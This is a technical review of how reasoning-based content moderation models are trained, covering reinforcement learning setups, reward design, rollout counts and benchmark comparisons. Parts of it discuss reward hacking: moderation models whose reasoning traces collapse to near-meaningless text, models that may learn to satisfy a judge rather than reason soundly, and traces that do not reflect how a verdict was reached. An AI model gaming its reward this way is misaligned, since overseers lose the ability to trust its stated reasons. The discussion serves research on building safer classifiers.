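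CoSA's policies often permit what ordinary safety data labels as harmful. On its game policy, reasoning traces raised Llama's score from 72.0 to 86.5. DynaGuardrail overlaps more with the training data, as Sreedhar and colleagues point out, so a model can rely more on what it already knows. On the tax-advice rules, traces lowered Gemma's score from 87.4 to 74.5. Reasoning therefore seems to help most when the supplied rule conflicts with what the model has already learned. For one of the Llama reasoning models, CoSA scores varied by about two points between sampled outputs, so Gemma's gain of 1.9 is weak evidence on its own.

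Cutting reasoning traces from about 300 tokens to 15 did not hurt performance on the standard benchmarks, but it removed most of Llama's gain on CoSA and nearly all of Gemma's. A possible explanation is that a single sentence is enough to name a familiar harm but too short to check a policy's conditions.

Better training data can help as much as a reasoning trace. When Sreedhar and colleagues added training dialogues with rules about which topics a chatbot may discuss, a Llama reasoning model's score on the custom policies rose from 87.1 to 89.3. They did not train a label-only model on the same dialogues, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a trace.

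### Comparing both modes of one model

Some models are trained both to reason before the verdict and to give the verdict directly, with a marker in the prompt or output that selects the mode. This avoids the problem with the Apple study, where the model was never trained to give direct verdicts. Sreedhar and colleagues trained two such models. In *AdaGuard*, Capital One tested its own model and DynaGuard-8B on policies from 20 content categories excluded from AdaGuard's training data. The table gives the F1 scores.

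| Model | Standard benchmarks, direct | With trace | New policies, direct | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA dual-mode, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| NVIDIA dual-mode, Gemma-3-4B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| AdaGuard | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 84.0 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Reasoning before the verdict adds an average of 0.8 points on new policies and 0.6 on the standard benchmarks. Two of the four models gain more on new policies and the other two gain more on the standard benchmarks, so a new policy does not by itself make reasoning worthwhile for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

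The average again combines opposite results on NVIDIA's two sets of custom policies. Turning the reasoning trace on raised the dual-mode Llama's score on CoSA from 83.2 to 86.5 and Gemma's from 79.7 to 84.2, but it lowered their DynaGuardrail scores by 0.7 and 3.6 points. An operator whose rules mostly restate common safety categories could probably leave the trace off, while one who allows slurs in a game or violence in fiction has more reason to use it.

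AdaGuard gained 1.6 points on new policies, but its average output grew from 116 tokens to 1,069, and the time per item rose from 2.6 seconds to 11.6.

### Learning from a few examples

An operator with a new policy may have only a few hundred labelled examples. Sreedhar and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning traces scored 84.2 on the standard benchmarks and 87.1 on the custom policies. This was close to the model trained on the full dataset, which scored 84.1 and 87.8. With only 500 examples, the scores were still 82.8 and 86.4.

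The result for 500 examples depends on 50 passes over the same data. In a separate experiment with fewer passes, models trained on 500 examples averaged only 74.6 on the standard benchmarks, below the 77.4 of the Llama model before any moderation training. So 500 examples can be enough, but the model needs to see them many times. (If the 5,000-example model had the paper's usual five passes, both models processed 25,000 examples in total.)

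Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models need less data than label-only models, but they did not train a label-only model on 500 or 5,000 examples. Label-only models may also work with less data, as the small encoder in the fixed-policy study did.

The custom-policy results support the claim better. Llama trained on 500 examples with reasoning traces beat the version trained on every label by 1.9 points on these policies. General reasoning ability may account for part of this. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with no moderation training, scored 83.6 on the custom policies, close to the label-only moderation model's 84.5. On the standard benchmarks, it scored only 68.4, compared with 83.2 for the label-only model. It could apply a supplied rule fairly well but had not learned the standard datasets' labeling criteria.

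### Unseen categories and jailbreaks

The models in NVIDIA's tables learned by imitation, whereas Zheng and colleagues trained RSafe with reinforcement learning. They tested it on WildGuardTest, which was not in its training data. About half of the test prompts are adversarial, meaning they disguise a request to get past a filter. The adaptive version of RSafe also received WildGuardTest's list of harm categories in its prompt. The table gives F1 scores.

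| Model | All prompts | Adversarial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 48.2 | 31.4 | 59.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 77.2 | 60.9 | 87.2 |
| RSafe | 77.2 | 66.8 | 84.5 |
| RSafe, adaptive | 82.3 | 71.7 | 89.9 |

RSafe tied with LlamaGuard overall, doing better on adversarial prompts and worse on ordinary ones. Supplying the right categories added 5.1 points, so RSafe does use the policy in its prompt. But the two systems differ in base model and training data, and Zheng and colleagues did not test a version of RSafe without reasoning on WildGuardTest. The results therefore don't show that reasoning caused RSafe's lead on adversarial prompts.

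The harm categories were also less new than the paper suggests. In a case study, Zheng and colleagues say that RSafe's original list lacked private information about individuals, but the list includes "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information). It also includes misinformation, the subject of their other case study. Some of the adaptive version's gain may come from matching the test set's labels. The privacy case, for example, uses a request for Superman's home address, which WildGuardTest labels as harmful.

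Zheng and colleagues did remove reasoning in a test on six datasets that were more familiar. Average F1 fell from 81.8 to 71.5, with more than half of the loss coming from one dataset, XSTest. Part of this drop may come from how GRPO works, so it may overstate how much reasoning helps. If a model outputs only a label, its rollouts may all be the same, which gives GRPO no training signal. RSafe without reasoning scored only 1.9 points above RSafe without reinforcement learning, so it may have learned little. A model fine-tuned on the same labels would have been a better comparison.

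### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, with weights that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a reasoning trace and a decision. The developer can edit the policy without retraining the model and can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The models are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under a policy.

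OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the models includes a test in which each item comes with several policies, and an answer counts as correct only if the model judges the item correctly under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI Moderation F1 | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
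| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If each item had five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time, assuming independent errors. Fine-tuning raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, compared with 2.5 to 4.2 points of F1 on the two public datasets. All of these models reason, so the gains show that training a reasoning model on policies helps, but not whether the reasoning trace itself does.

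OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be better for more complex risks. It recommends the reasoning approach when a harm is changing quickly, when labelled examples are scarce, or when a subject is too nuanced for a small classifier. In March 2026 it added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the same model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

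Tests by other companies give mixed results. In Alibaba's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B with thinking on both the added shopping rules and the changed categories.

Capital One's results on new policies were better, but they also show that more reasoning can hurt. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 86.7 at low effort, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high. Its average output was 199, 570 and 1,600 tokens, respectively. Scores on all five standard benchmarks also fell from medium to high effort. Some of the longest traces may have run out of space before reaching a verdict, or the extra reasoning may have replaced correct verdicts with wrong ones. In either case, an operator should test low effort on the actual policy before using more reasoning.

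## Setting up the training

To train a reasoning moderation model with reinforcement learning, a developer has to choose a starting model, a set of labelled examples and the number of attempts the model makes at each example. GRPO learns from an example only when those attempts earn different rewards, which explains much of what developers have found about all three choices. A few hundred good labels can be enough. Reinforcement learning tends to add less after heavy supervised training, and in one case it lowered accuracy.

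### One input in RSafe's training

Zheng and colleagues start RSafe from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, and give it no example traces to imitate. In the prompt, they describe the model as a policy expert, list 18 categories of unsafe content and ask whether a message falls under any of them. The model has to reason inside "think" tags and then box its verdict.

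For each input, the model writes four rollouts. A program gives each one a reward:

reward = a × format + (1 − a) × accuracy

Format is 1 if the rollout follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is 1 if the layout is right and the verdict matches the correct label, and 0 otherwise. The weight a sets how much reward a rollout can get for its layout alone.

Suppose the input is the tenant's post about burning the building down, the correct label is "safe", and a is 0.1, chosen for illustration. All four rollouts follow the layout, but one ends in "unsafe".

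| Rollout | Verdict | Format | Accuracy | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.225 |
| 2 | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.225 |
| 3 | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.225 |
| 4 | unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.675 |

The average reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.775. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this average, so the three correct rollouts get +0.225 each and the wrong one gets −0.675. The rarer outcome always gets an advantage that is larger in magnitude, so if only one rollout had been correct, it would have got +0.675 and the other three −0.225 each.

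Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. RSafe's training objective multiplies the advantage by the log-probability of the whole rollout, so training adjusts the probability of every token in the trace as well as the verdict. If rollout 2 reached "safe" by misreading the policy's exemption, training makes that misreading more likely too.

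An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict the expected reward and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's average reward instead. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, chose GRPO for their work on hateful memes partly to avoid the extra network, which roughly doubles the memory that training needs.

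GRPO usually limits how much training changes the model in two ways. Clipping limits how far a single update can change the probability of a rollout. The KL penalty discourages drift from a frozen copy of the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. RSafe's objective includes this penalty. Liu and colleagues at Meta dropped it because their moderation models did consistently better without it. Removing it probably left the models freer to try different arguments.

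### When every rollout gets the same reward

When all four rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the input. This happens when all four are correct and earn 1 each, or when all four are wrong but follow the layout and earn 0.1 each.

This happens more often as a model improves. The table gives the chance that a whole group agrees, assuming the rollouts are independent and all follow the layout.

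| Chance that one rollout is right | 4 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

With four rollouts, an input that the model gets right 95% of the time produces a useful group only about one time in five. Such inputs can be common. Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA sampled four answers to each example in the training set of a model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and all four were correct on 85% of the examples. A GRPO run on that whole set with four rollouts would use most of its computing power on groups with no signal.

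A layout error can reinforce wrong verdicts by breaking a tie in the rewards. Suppose all four verdicts are wrong and one rollout also omits the box. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.075, so the three wrong answers with the correct layout get an advantage of +0.025 and become slightly more probable.

In RSafe this push is much smaller than the +0.225 for a correct verdict. But many versions of GRPO, including Meta's, also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A missing box in the group of wrong answers is then penalized as heavily as a wrong verdict in the group of right ones, because both groups produce advantages of about +0.58 for three rollouts and −1.73 for the fourth.

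The division also cancels the effect of *a* whenever all the rollouts follow the layout. Raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 would shrink the advantages in the first example to +0.025 and −0.075 under RSafe's formula, but would not change them if the formula included the division. A developer who copies RSafe's reward should therefore check which formula the training software uses.

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to label the prompt, the reply and the type of harm. The reward multiplies the format score by the sum of the label scores instead of adding them, so a rollout that gets every label wrong earns zero even if its format is correct.

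### Choosing a starting model

Reinforcement learning can start from an ordinary instruction-following model, from one that has first learned to imitate example traces, or from a model that already reasons. Yu and colleagues compared all three using versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images. The second model learned from 2,000 traces that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the correct answers. The reasoning model was VLAA-Thinker, which was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

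| Starting point | Average trace after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 52 tokens |
| Reasoning model | 66 tokens |
| After supervised fine-tuning on traces | 114 tokens |

Across five evaluation tasks, each version did better on some and worse on others, and none was best overall. The starting point had a clearer effect on length, with the fine-tuned version writing traces more than twice as long as the ordinary model's, even though the instructions to GPT-4o had asked for concise reasoning. Yu and colleagues chose the ordinary model for ProGuard because its reasoning used fewer tokens with no overall loss of performance. However, a trace of 52 tokens is only two or three sentences, so such short traces may not suit an operator who wants detailed explanations.

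Kmainasi and colleagues, by contrast, report that GRPO has limited benefits without supervised fine-tuning first, because the model has to learn the output layout and the task at the same time. Their layout is more demanding than RSafe's, with a reasoning trace, a label and a separate explanation for the reader. This may be why they needed supervised fine-tuning while RSafe and ProGuard did not.

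After supervised fine-tuning on traces, GRPO raised the model's macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.80 on Hateful Memes and from 0.54 to 0.60 on a set of Arabic propaganda memes. These results come from a single random seed, so the smaller gain is weak evidence of improvement.

RSafe shows that reinforcement learning can work without example reasoning traces when the output format is simple. Training on about 10,000 examples raised the model's average F1 on six datasets from 69.6 to 81.8, though XSTest alone accounted for more than half of the gain. The main limitation, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model trained without example traces can reason only as well as its base model allows.

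### Meta's results with a few hundred labels

Liu and colleagues at Meta make the strongest case for skipping supervised training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three tasks drawn from the company's production data, with 661 reinforcement learning examples for one task and 200 for another. Reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

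This could save a moderation team a lot of work. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples themselves, then train expert reviewers for a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need correcting. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

The comparison with supervised training may favour reinforcement learning somewhat, because Meta's team used high-quality reinforcement learning examples, sampled in the same way as the company's ground-truth standard. If the much larger supervised sets contained more doubtful labels, some of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from better data.

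Training with fewer labels can still take a lot of computing power. With 64 rollouts per input, the model writes more than 42,000 traces and verdicts in one pass over 661 examples. Operators with few experts will probably accept more computation in exchange for needing fewer labels, but a team with plenty of reliable labels has less reason to.

Meta also tried combining the two methods. When supervised fine-tuning used thousands of examples, adding reinforcement learning typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. When it used tens of thousands, the extra gain shrank and eventually levelled off. (The choice also affected what kinds of errors appeared in the traces.)

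Liu and colleagues think that heavy supervised training ties a model to learned patterns, so it explores fewer alternatives during reinforcement learning. A simpler possibility is that a model that has learned the task well makes fewer errors, so there is less to correct and more of its rollout groups are unanimous. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since more rollouts would help with unanimous groups but might not help a model that always reasons the same way.

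The *YuFeng-XGuard* results described earlier fit this pattern. GRPO helped much less when the model gave its label first, as it had in supervised training, than when it explained first.

### NVIDIA's negative result

Sreedhar and colleagues tried GRPO on their moderation models, but every GRPO-trained model scored below its counterpart fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They varied the number of rollouts from 4 to 16, along with the sampling temperature (which controls how varied the rollouts are), the learning rate and the KL penalty. They also tried different reward weights for false positives and false negatives, because models trained with GRPO tended to miss harmful content.

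The best run started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples with traces and continued with GRPO on difficult examples. Compared with the starting model, F1 rose by 1% on the JailbreakBench responses but fell by 1–2% on all the other prompt and response tests, and the average fell by 1.1%. Adding difficult examples to the training set and repeating supervised fine-tuning instead produced a gain of about 0.5%.

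One likely reason is that the competing eight-billion-parameter model learned from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many. Imitating such a large teacher may give a small model better arguments than it would find through trial and error. The starting model was also already right on most of its training data, which left little for GRPO to improve.

The number of rollouts may have mattered too. On one of Meta's tasks, performance barely changed between 8 and 16 rollouts and rose sharply only at 32 and 64, more than NVIDIA tried. But RSafe used 4 rollouts and ProGuard 16, so a small number doesn't rule out success.

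The NVIDIA result is a good reason to fine-tune on a strong model's traces before trying GRPO, at least for a team that has access to such a model and whose policy resembles public safety datasets. It applies less to Meta, where policies are internal and expert labels are scarce. Sreedhar and colleagues present the result as a difficulty in their setup and call for further work on difficult examples.

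### Choosing examples the model finds uncertain

The model learns nothing from groups of answers that all give the same verdict, so it makes sense to look for inputs on which its verdicts vary. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on one of Meta's tasks. Before training, they sampled six answers to each example, two at each of three temperatures. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers differed. They then ran GRPO on different subsets.

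| Training examples | Reported number | F1 (interval) | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 disagreements worked as well as training on all 677 examples. The difference in F1 is too small to matter, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.85 to 0.90, which suggests that the model ranked posts better. Training on only the easy examples worked worst, as one would expect if most of their groups were unanimous.

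Liu and colleagues report a total of 677 examples, but their counts of 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples add up to 703. They also report 601 disagreement and easy examples combined, but those counts add up to 627. Both differences are 26, so there were most likely 540 easy examples. This wouldn't change the finding about the 61 disagreements.

Liu and colleagues also write that removing hard examples consistently improves performance, but in their table, removing only the hard examples lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86. The clearest improvement came after removing the easy examples as well.

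Hard examples still need care, since some may be hard because the label is wrong. Suppose a post has the wrong label and one rollout out of 16 happens to match it. With a = 0.1, that rollout gets an advantage of +0.84 while each of the others gets −0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation raises its advantage to nearly 3.9. GRPO would then strongly reinforce a mistaken verdict because almost every rollout had disagreed with the label.

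*BLM-Guard* (2026), which describes a moderation model for video advertisements, takes the opposite approach from Meta. Its developers sample four answers to each supervised training example and keep the examples that the model gets wrong every time. The model can still learn from these examples if a later rollout succeeds. BLM-Guard's reward also includes a critique based on written principles, so wrong answers can earn different rewards. With RSafe's reward, most of these examples would probably produce unanimous groups. NVIDIA took a middle course, treating an example as difficult when two or three of four answers were right, partly to separate real difficulty from labelling errors.

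Finding disagreements does not require labels. A team could sample verdicts on thousands of unlabelled posts and ask its experts to label only those where the verdicts differ. Meta's team already had labels for all 677 examples and did not directly test whether this reduces labelling, but the method would work the same way. Only 61 of the examples (9%) produced disagreements, so a team needs a fairly large pool to find enough of them.

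Kmainasi and colleagues trained without expert labels. They sampled five predictions for each unlabelled meme and kept 2,000 memes per task on which three or four of the five agreed. During training, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each meme, and those that matched the majority verdict earned a reward. Macro-F1 rose by 1.5 points on the Arabic memes and fell by a point on Hateful Memes. The researchers suspect the fall came from a mismatch between the unlabelled English memes and the test set. A more basic danger is that when the majority is wrong, this reward trains the model to give wrong answers more consistently.

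### Keeping the examples varied

A training set of only uncertain cases can still be too narrow. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. Heavy supervised fine-tuning made the model flag more harmless inputs. When the harmless examples used for GRPO resembled those from the supervised stage, the model received a nearly perfect reward in training but became less accurate on harmless inputs in testing. The developers therefore used separate examples for the two stages and drew some of the harmless ones for GRPO from datasets the model had never seen.

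A rising reward during training may mean only that the model has become better at familiar examples, so the developer also needs to track false positives on harmless content from other sources. Zheng and colleagues addressed this risk by taking equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples from each main dataset and adding prompts from OR-Bench, a collection that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

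Models that handle several kinds of content also need a balance of each kind in their training data. Yu and colleagues trained versions of their model on 60,000 examples of text, images, and text with images. When only 10,000 of the examples were images, the model failed almost completely at judging whether images were safe. Cutting text with images to the same number did much less damage. A version with equal numbers of each kind was the best or close to the best on every task.

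Yu and colleagues also varied the policy itself. For each example, they shuffled the numbers attached to the harm categories and sometimes removed a category, so that the model had to use the list in the prompt instead of a memorised one. If the right category was missing, the model had to flag this and suggest a name for the harm. This is an easy way to prepare a model for changing rules, although they did not report a version trained without it.

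### Rollouts, batch size and training time

More rollouts give GRPO a better estimate of the average reward and a better chance of finding both right and wrong verdicts. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on two of Meta's tasks. Their scores are probably recall at 90% precision, which they used in most of their other experiments.

| Task | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
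|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Task 2 gained little after 32 rollouts, while Task 1 needed 64. Task 1's score then fell from 0.65 to 0.55 at 128 rollouts. The table has no confidence intervals, so the drop may be chance, but it suggests that scores can vary a lot between runs. A developer could reasonably start with 16 or 32 rollouts and increase the number if many groups are unanimous.

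Batch size, the number of samples used for each model update, also had a large effect. On Task 1, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with a batch of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with 2,048 or 4,096. Liu and colleagues recommend at least 1,024. A team with few GPUs can reach that size by adding up the gradients from several smaller batches before each update.

These effects may overlap. If Meta's team kept the number of inputs per update fixed, using more rollouts also made the batch larger. Papers also count batches differently. If RSafe's batch size of 128 refers to inputs, each update uses 512 rollouts. If ProGuard's batch size of 512 also refers to inputs, each update uses 8,192 rollouts. A developer who copies a batch size from a paper needs to know whether it counts inputs or rollouts.

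Recall at 90% precision can also exaggerate an improvement. It depends on the posts the model scores highest, and a few false positives among them can lower it sharply. A rise from 0.18 to 0.81 doesn't mean the model gets four times as many verdicts right. Meta's scores aren't comparable across experiments either. The same model on the same task reaches an F1 of at most 0.61 in the experiments on rewards and 0.87 in the one on filtering.

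Longer training helped up to a point. Performance was poor and unstable with 0.6 to 1.2 billion training tokens, rose sharply at 2.4 billion, and improved little between 4.8 and 9.6 billion. Liu and colleagues describe this as an S-shaped curve, so an early plateau may just mean that the model needs more training.

The choice of software affects how much GPU time training takes. Meta's team processed 4,600 tokens per second on each GPU with the Verl library and 1,854 with the TRL library. At those speeds, 2.4 billion tokens would take about 145 GPU-hours with Verl and 360 with TRL. The amount of training also varies widely between projects. RSafe's three passes over about 10,000 examples produced about 120,000 rollouts, while ProGuard's single pass over 87,000 examples produced about 1.4 million.

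### More consistent verdicts

Much of Meta's gain from reinforcement learning was the consistency described earlier. On Task 2, reinforcement learning made a single rollout 10 points more accurate, but a majority vote among 32 rollouts from the supervised model would have provided about half of that improvement. The other half came from inputs that most of the supervised model's rollouts got wrong.

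For a platform that checks millions of posts, reinforcement learning still takes less compute than voting, because the platform runs the extra rollouts once, during training, instead of every time it checks a post.

Liu and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the possible gain from reinforcement learning in advance. They sample the supervised model many times and count how often at least one rollout is right. The difference between that figure and the accuracy of a single rollout is a loose upper limit on the gain. With only two possible labels, the limit is very loose, since a model that guessed at random would almost always be right at least once in 32 rollouts.

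Because the model chooses between only two verdicts, it is hard to tell whether it learned to reason better or only to choose better between answers it could already give. In mathematics, a correct answer among many attempts is fairly good evidence that the model can solve the problem, but in moderation it may be a lucky guess. Before starting a run, it is therefore probably more useful to check what share of inputs receive both verdicts across repeated attempts than whether any attempt is correct.

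## Designing the reward

A model can get an outcome reward for a correct label whether its argument is careful, false or almost absent. In Meta's experiments, reasoning traces shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 under such a reward. Developers have also tried rewarding more specific labels, traces of a certain length, and the quality of the trace. Rewarding quality seems to make the labels more accurate too, but only a few comparisons support this, and the model may partly be learning to write what the judge scores highly.

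### What an outcome reward leaves out

As the rent post showed, a trace that misreads the policy receives the same reward as a careful one if both end in the right label. A trace that contains only "This looks fine" also receives that reward if its label is right. *AutoRubric* (2025) describes this problem for models that reason about images, and *Judge Before Answer* (2025) adds that even a trace that contradicts its own conclusion can receive the full reward.

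An outcome reward can still favour good reasoning indirectly, because careful traces should reach the right label more often. This effect is weaker when careless traces are also often right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's traces are careful. On a mathematics problem, careful traces might reach the right answer 80% of the time and careless ones 2%, so about 98% of the rewarded rollouts would contain careful reasoning. In moderation the figures might be 90% and 75%, and then only 55% of the rewarded rollouts would. Careless traces can often be right in moderation because random guessing between two labels is right half the time, and always answering "safe" is right even more often when most posts are acceptable.

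In mathematics and programming, software can also check the steps. A compiler reports errors in code, and a program can often verify a line of algebra. Liu and colleagues at Meta point out that moderation has no comparable "safety compiler" for checking a reasoning trace.

Rewarding only the verdict may be enough to improve the reasoning when the verdict depends on it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge model that marks each step of a solution as valid or invalid and then gives an overall verdict. Only the overall verdict earns a reward, but if the model can't get it right without tracking the steps, training should favour reasoning that checks them accurately. The same might happen when a moderation model applies a policy with several linked conditions. It probably wouldn't happen with an openly violent threat, which the model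 can label correctly without much checking.

Results from other reasoning tasks suggest that developers shouldn't count on outcome rewards alone to produce reasoning that affects the verdict or shows how it was reached. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks with outcome rewards. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 tasks the reasoning trace came to have less effect on the answer, and on 17 it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the trace. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, so the problem could be worse in two-label moderation, though they did not test that.

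### Length collapse

The clearest sign of trouble in training moderation models is length collapse. When Liu and colleagues at Meta rewarded a model only for matching the label, accuracy soon stopped improving and the reasoning traces grew steadily shorter. By the end, the model wrote a very brief or nearly meaningless explanation followed by "True" or "False".

An outcome reward gives no credit for brevity, so something else must have shortened the traces. A long trace gives the model more chances to break the layout or abandon a correct verdict. GRPO can also favour short answers because some versions average each update over the tokens in a rollout, which gives each token of a short correct rollout a larger update than each token of a long one. Meta's team switched from normalizing over tokens to normalizing over whole sequences, and *BLM-Guard* did the reverse. Neither reports how the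 change affected trace length.

Meta calls the collapse reward hacking, meaning the model exploited the reward without doing what the developers wanted. The term is fair if the developers wanted reasons. But the reward depended only on correct labels, and a model that can recognise a violation directly does not need 250 words of reasoning. An operator who never reads the traces might welcome shorter ones, provided that longer traces would not have improved the labels.

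An outcome reward doesn't always make the reasoning collapse in length. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports a version trained using GRPO with no reward for length. Average output went from 278 to 281 tokens in the three-billion-parameter model and stayed at 280 in the seven-billion-parameter model. Both models had first learned to imitate long traces in three passes over 181,000 examples, and GRPO then used only inputs on which their verdicts varied. Either choice could have kept the traces long. The KL penalty can't explain the difference from Meta's result, because both teams had switched it off.

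### Meta's four reward terms

To stop the collapse, Meta's team added two terms to the usual accuracy and format rewards:

reward = ¼ accuracy + ¼ format + ¼ length + ¼ rubric

The length term rewards outputs within a target range that leaves room for an argument. For the rubric term, a judge model or human annotators give the whole trace a single score covering whether it follows the instructions, agrees with the policy and applies the criteria correctly. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge must assess whether the trace compares the two profile images correctly.

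If all terms have equal weights, the trace can contribute more to the reward than the verdict does. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical rollouts on the rent post, scoring each term as 0 or 1.

| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Length | Rubric | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", careful trace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Safe", long trace that invents a rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
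| "Safe", almost no trace | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Unsafe", trace that satisfies the judge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The wrong verdict receives a higher reward than a correct verdict with almost no reasoning trace. Its reward is also no lower than the average of 0.75, so GRPO would not discourage it. In practice, a good judge would often mark down a trace that leads to the wrong label, which would reduce the problem. A developer can also avoid it by giving accuracy a larger weight. *Genesis* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, weights the correct answer above the rubric and the rubric above the format.

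Meta tested the terms on one of its three tasks. The table gives the scores, with an interval for each F1.

| Model and reward | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.41–0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, with length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.38–0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, with length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40–0.55 |
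| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.70 |

The full reward raised F1 over the baseline by 12 points on Qwen3-8B and 13 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The F1 intervals for the baseline and the full reward overlap on both models, but the difference could still be real. If they are 95% intervals with independent errors, the gains are about 1.8 and 2.0 standard errors, which is weak evidence for either model alone and somewhat better evidence for the two together. The intervals probably don't cover variation between training runs, which can be large.

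The contribution of each term is less certain. Liu and colleagues credit the length term with a 7% improvement and the rubric term with 12%, but each figure comes from the model on which that term did better. The length term did not improve Qwen3-8B's F1, and the rubric term added only 6 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also did not test the rubric term without the length term on this task. On another task, where people had supplied the rubric labels, adding the rubric term to the accuracy and format terms raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 4%.

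If the rubric does help, better reasoning is only one possible cause. A rubric also gives GRPO a training signal when every rollout has the right label, since the traces can still earn different scores. This fits Meta's training results, where the outcome reward soon levelled off while the rubric score kept rising for most of the run. Liu and colleagues think the model was learning more about the structure of the task. It may also have been learning what the judge rewards, since the rubric score could rise in either case.

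### Asking for more than "safe" or "unsafe"

A simpler way to make guessing harder is to ask for a more specific label. In the GRPO experiment with *YuFeng-XGuard*, a rollout earned 0.5 for correctly labeling a post safe or unsafe and another 0.5 for the right category of violation, and it lost 0.2 if the format was wrong. XGuard's policy has 28 categories of harm, so a model that knew a post was unsafe but picked the category at random would earn the second 0.5 about 4% of the time.

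Category credit also separates rollouts that a two-label reward would score the same. If four rollouts all correctly call a post "unsafe" but only one names the right category, they earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and GRPO can learn from the difference. Category credit helps much less with acceptable posts, because "safe" has no subcategories.

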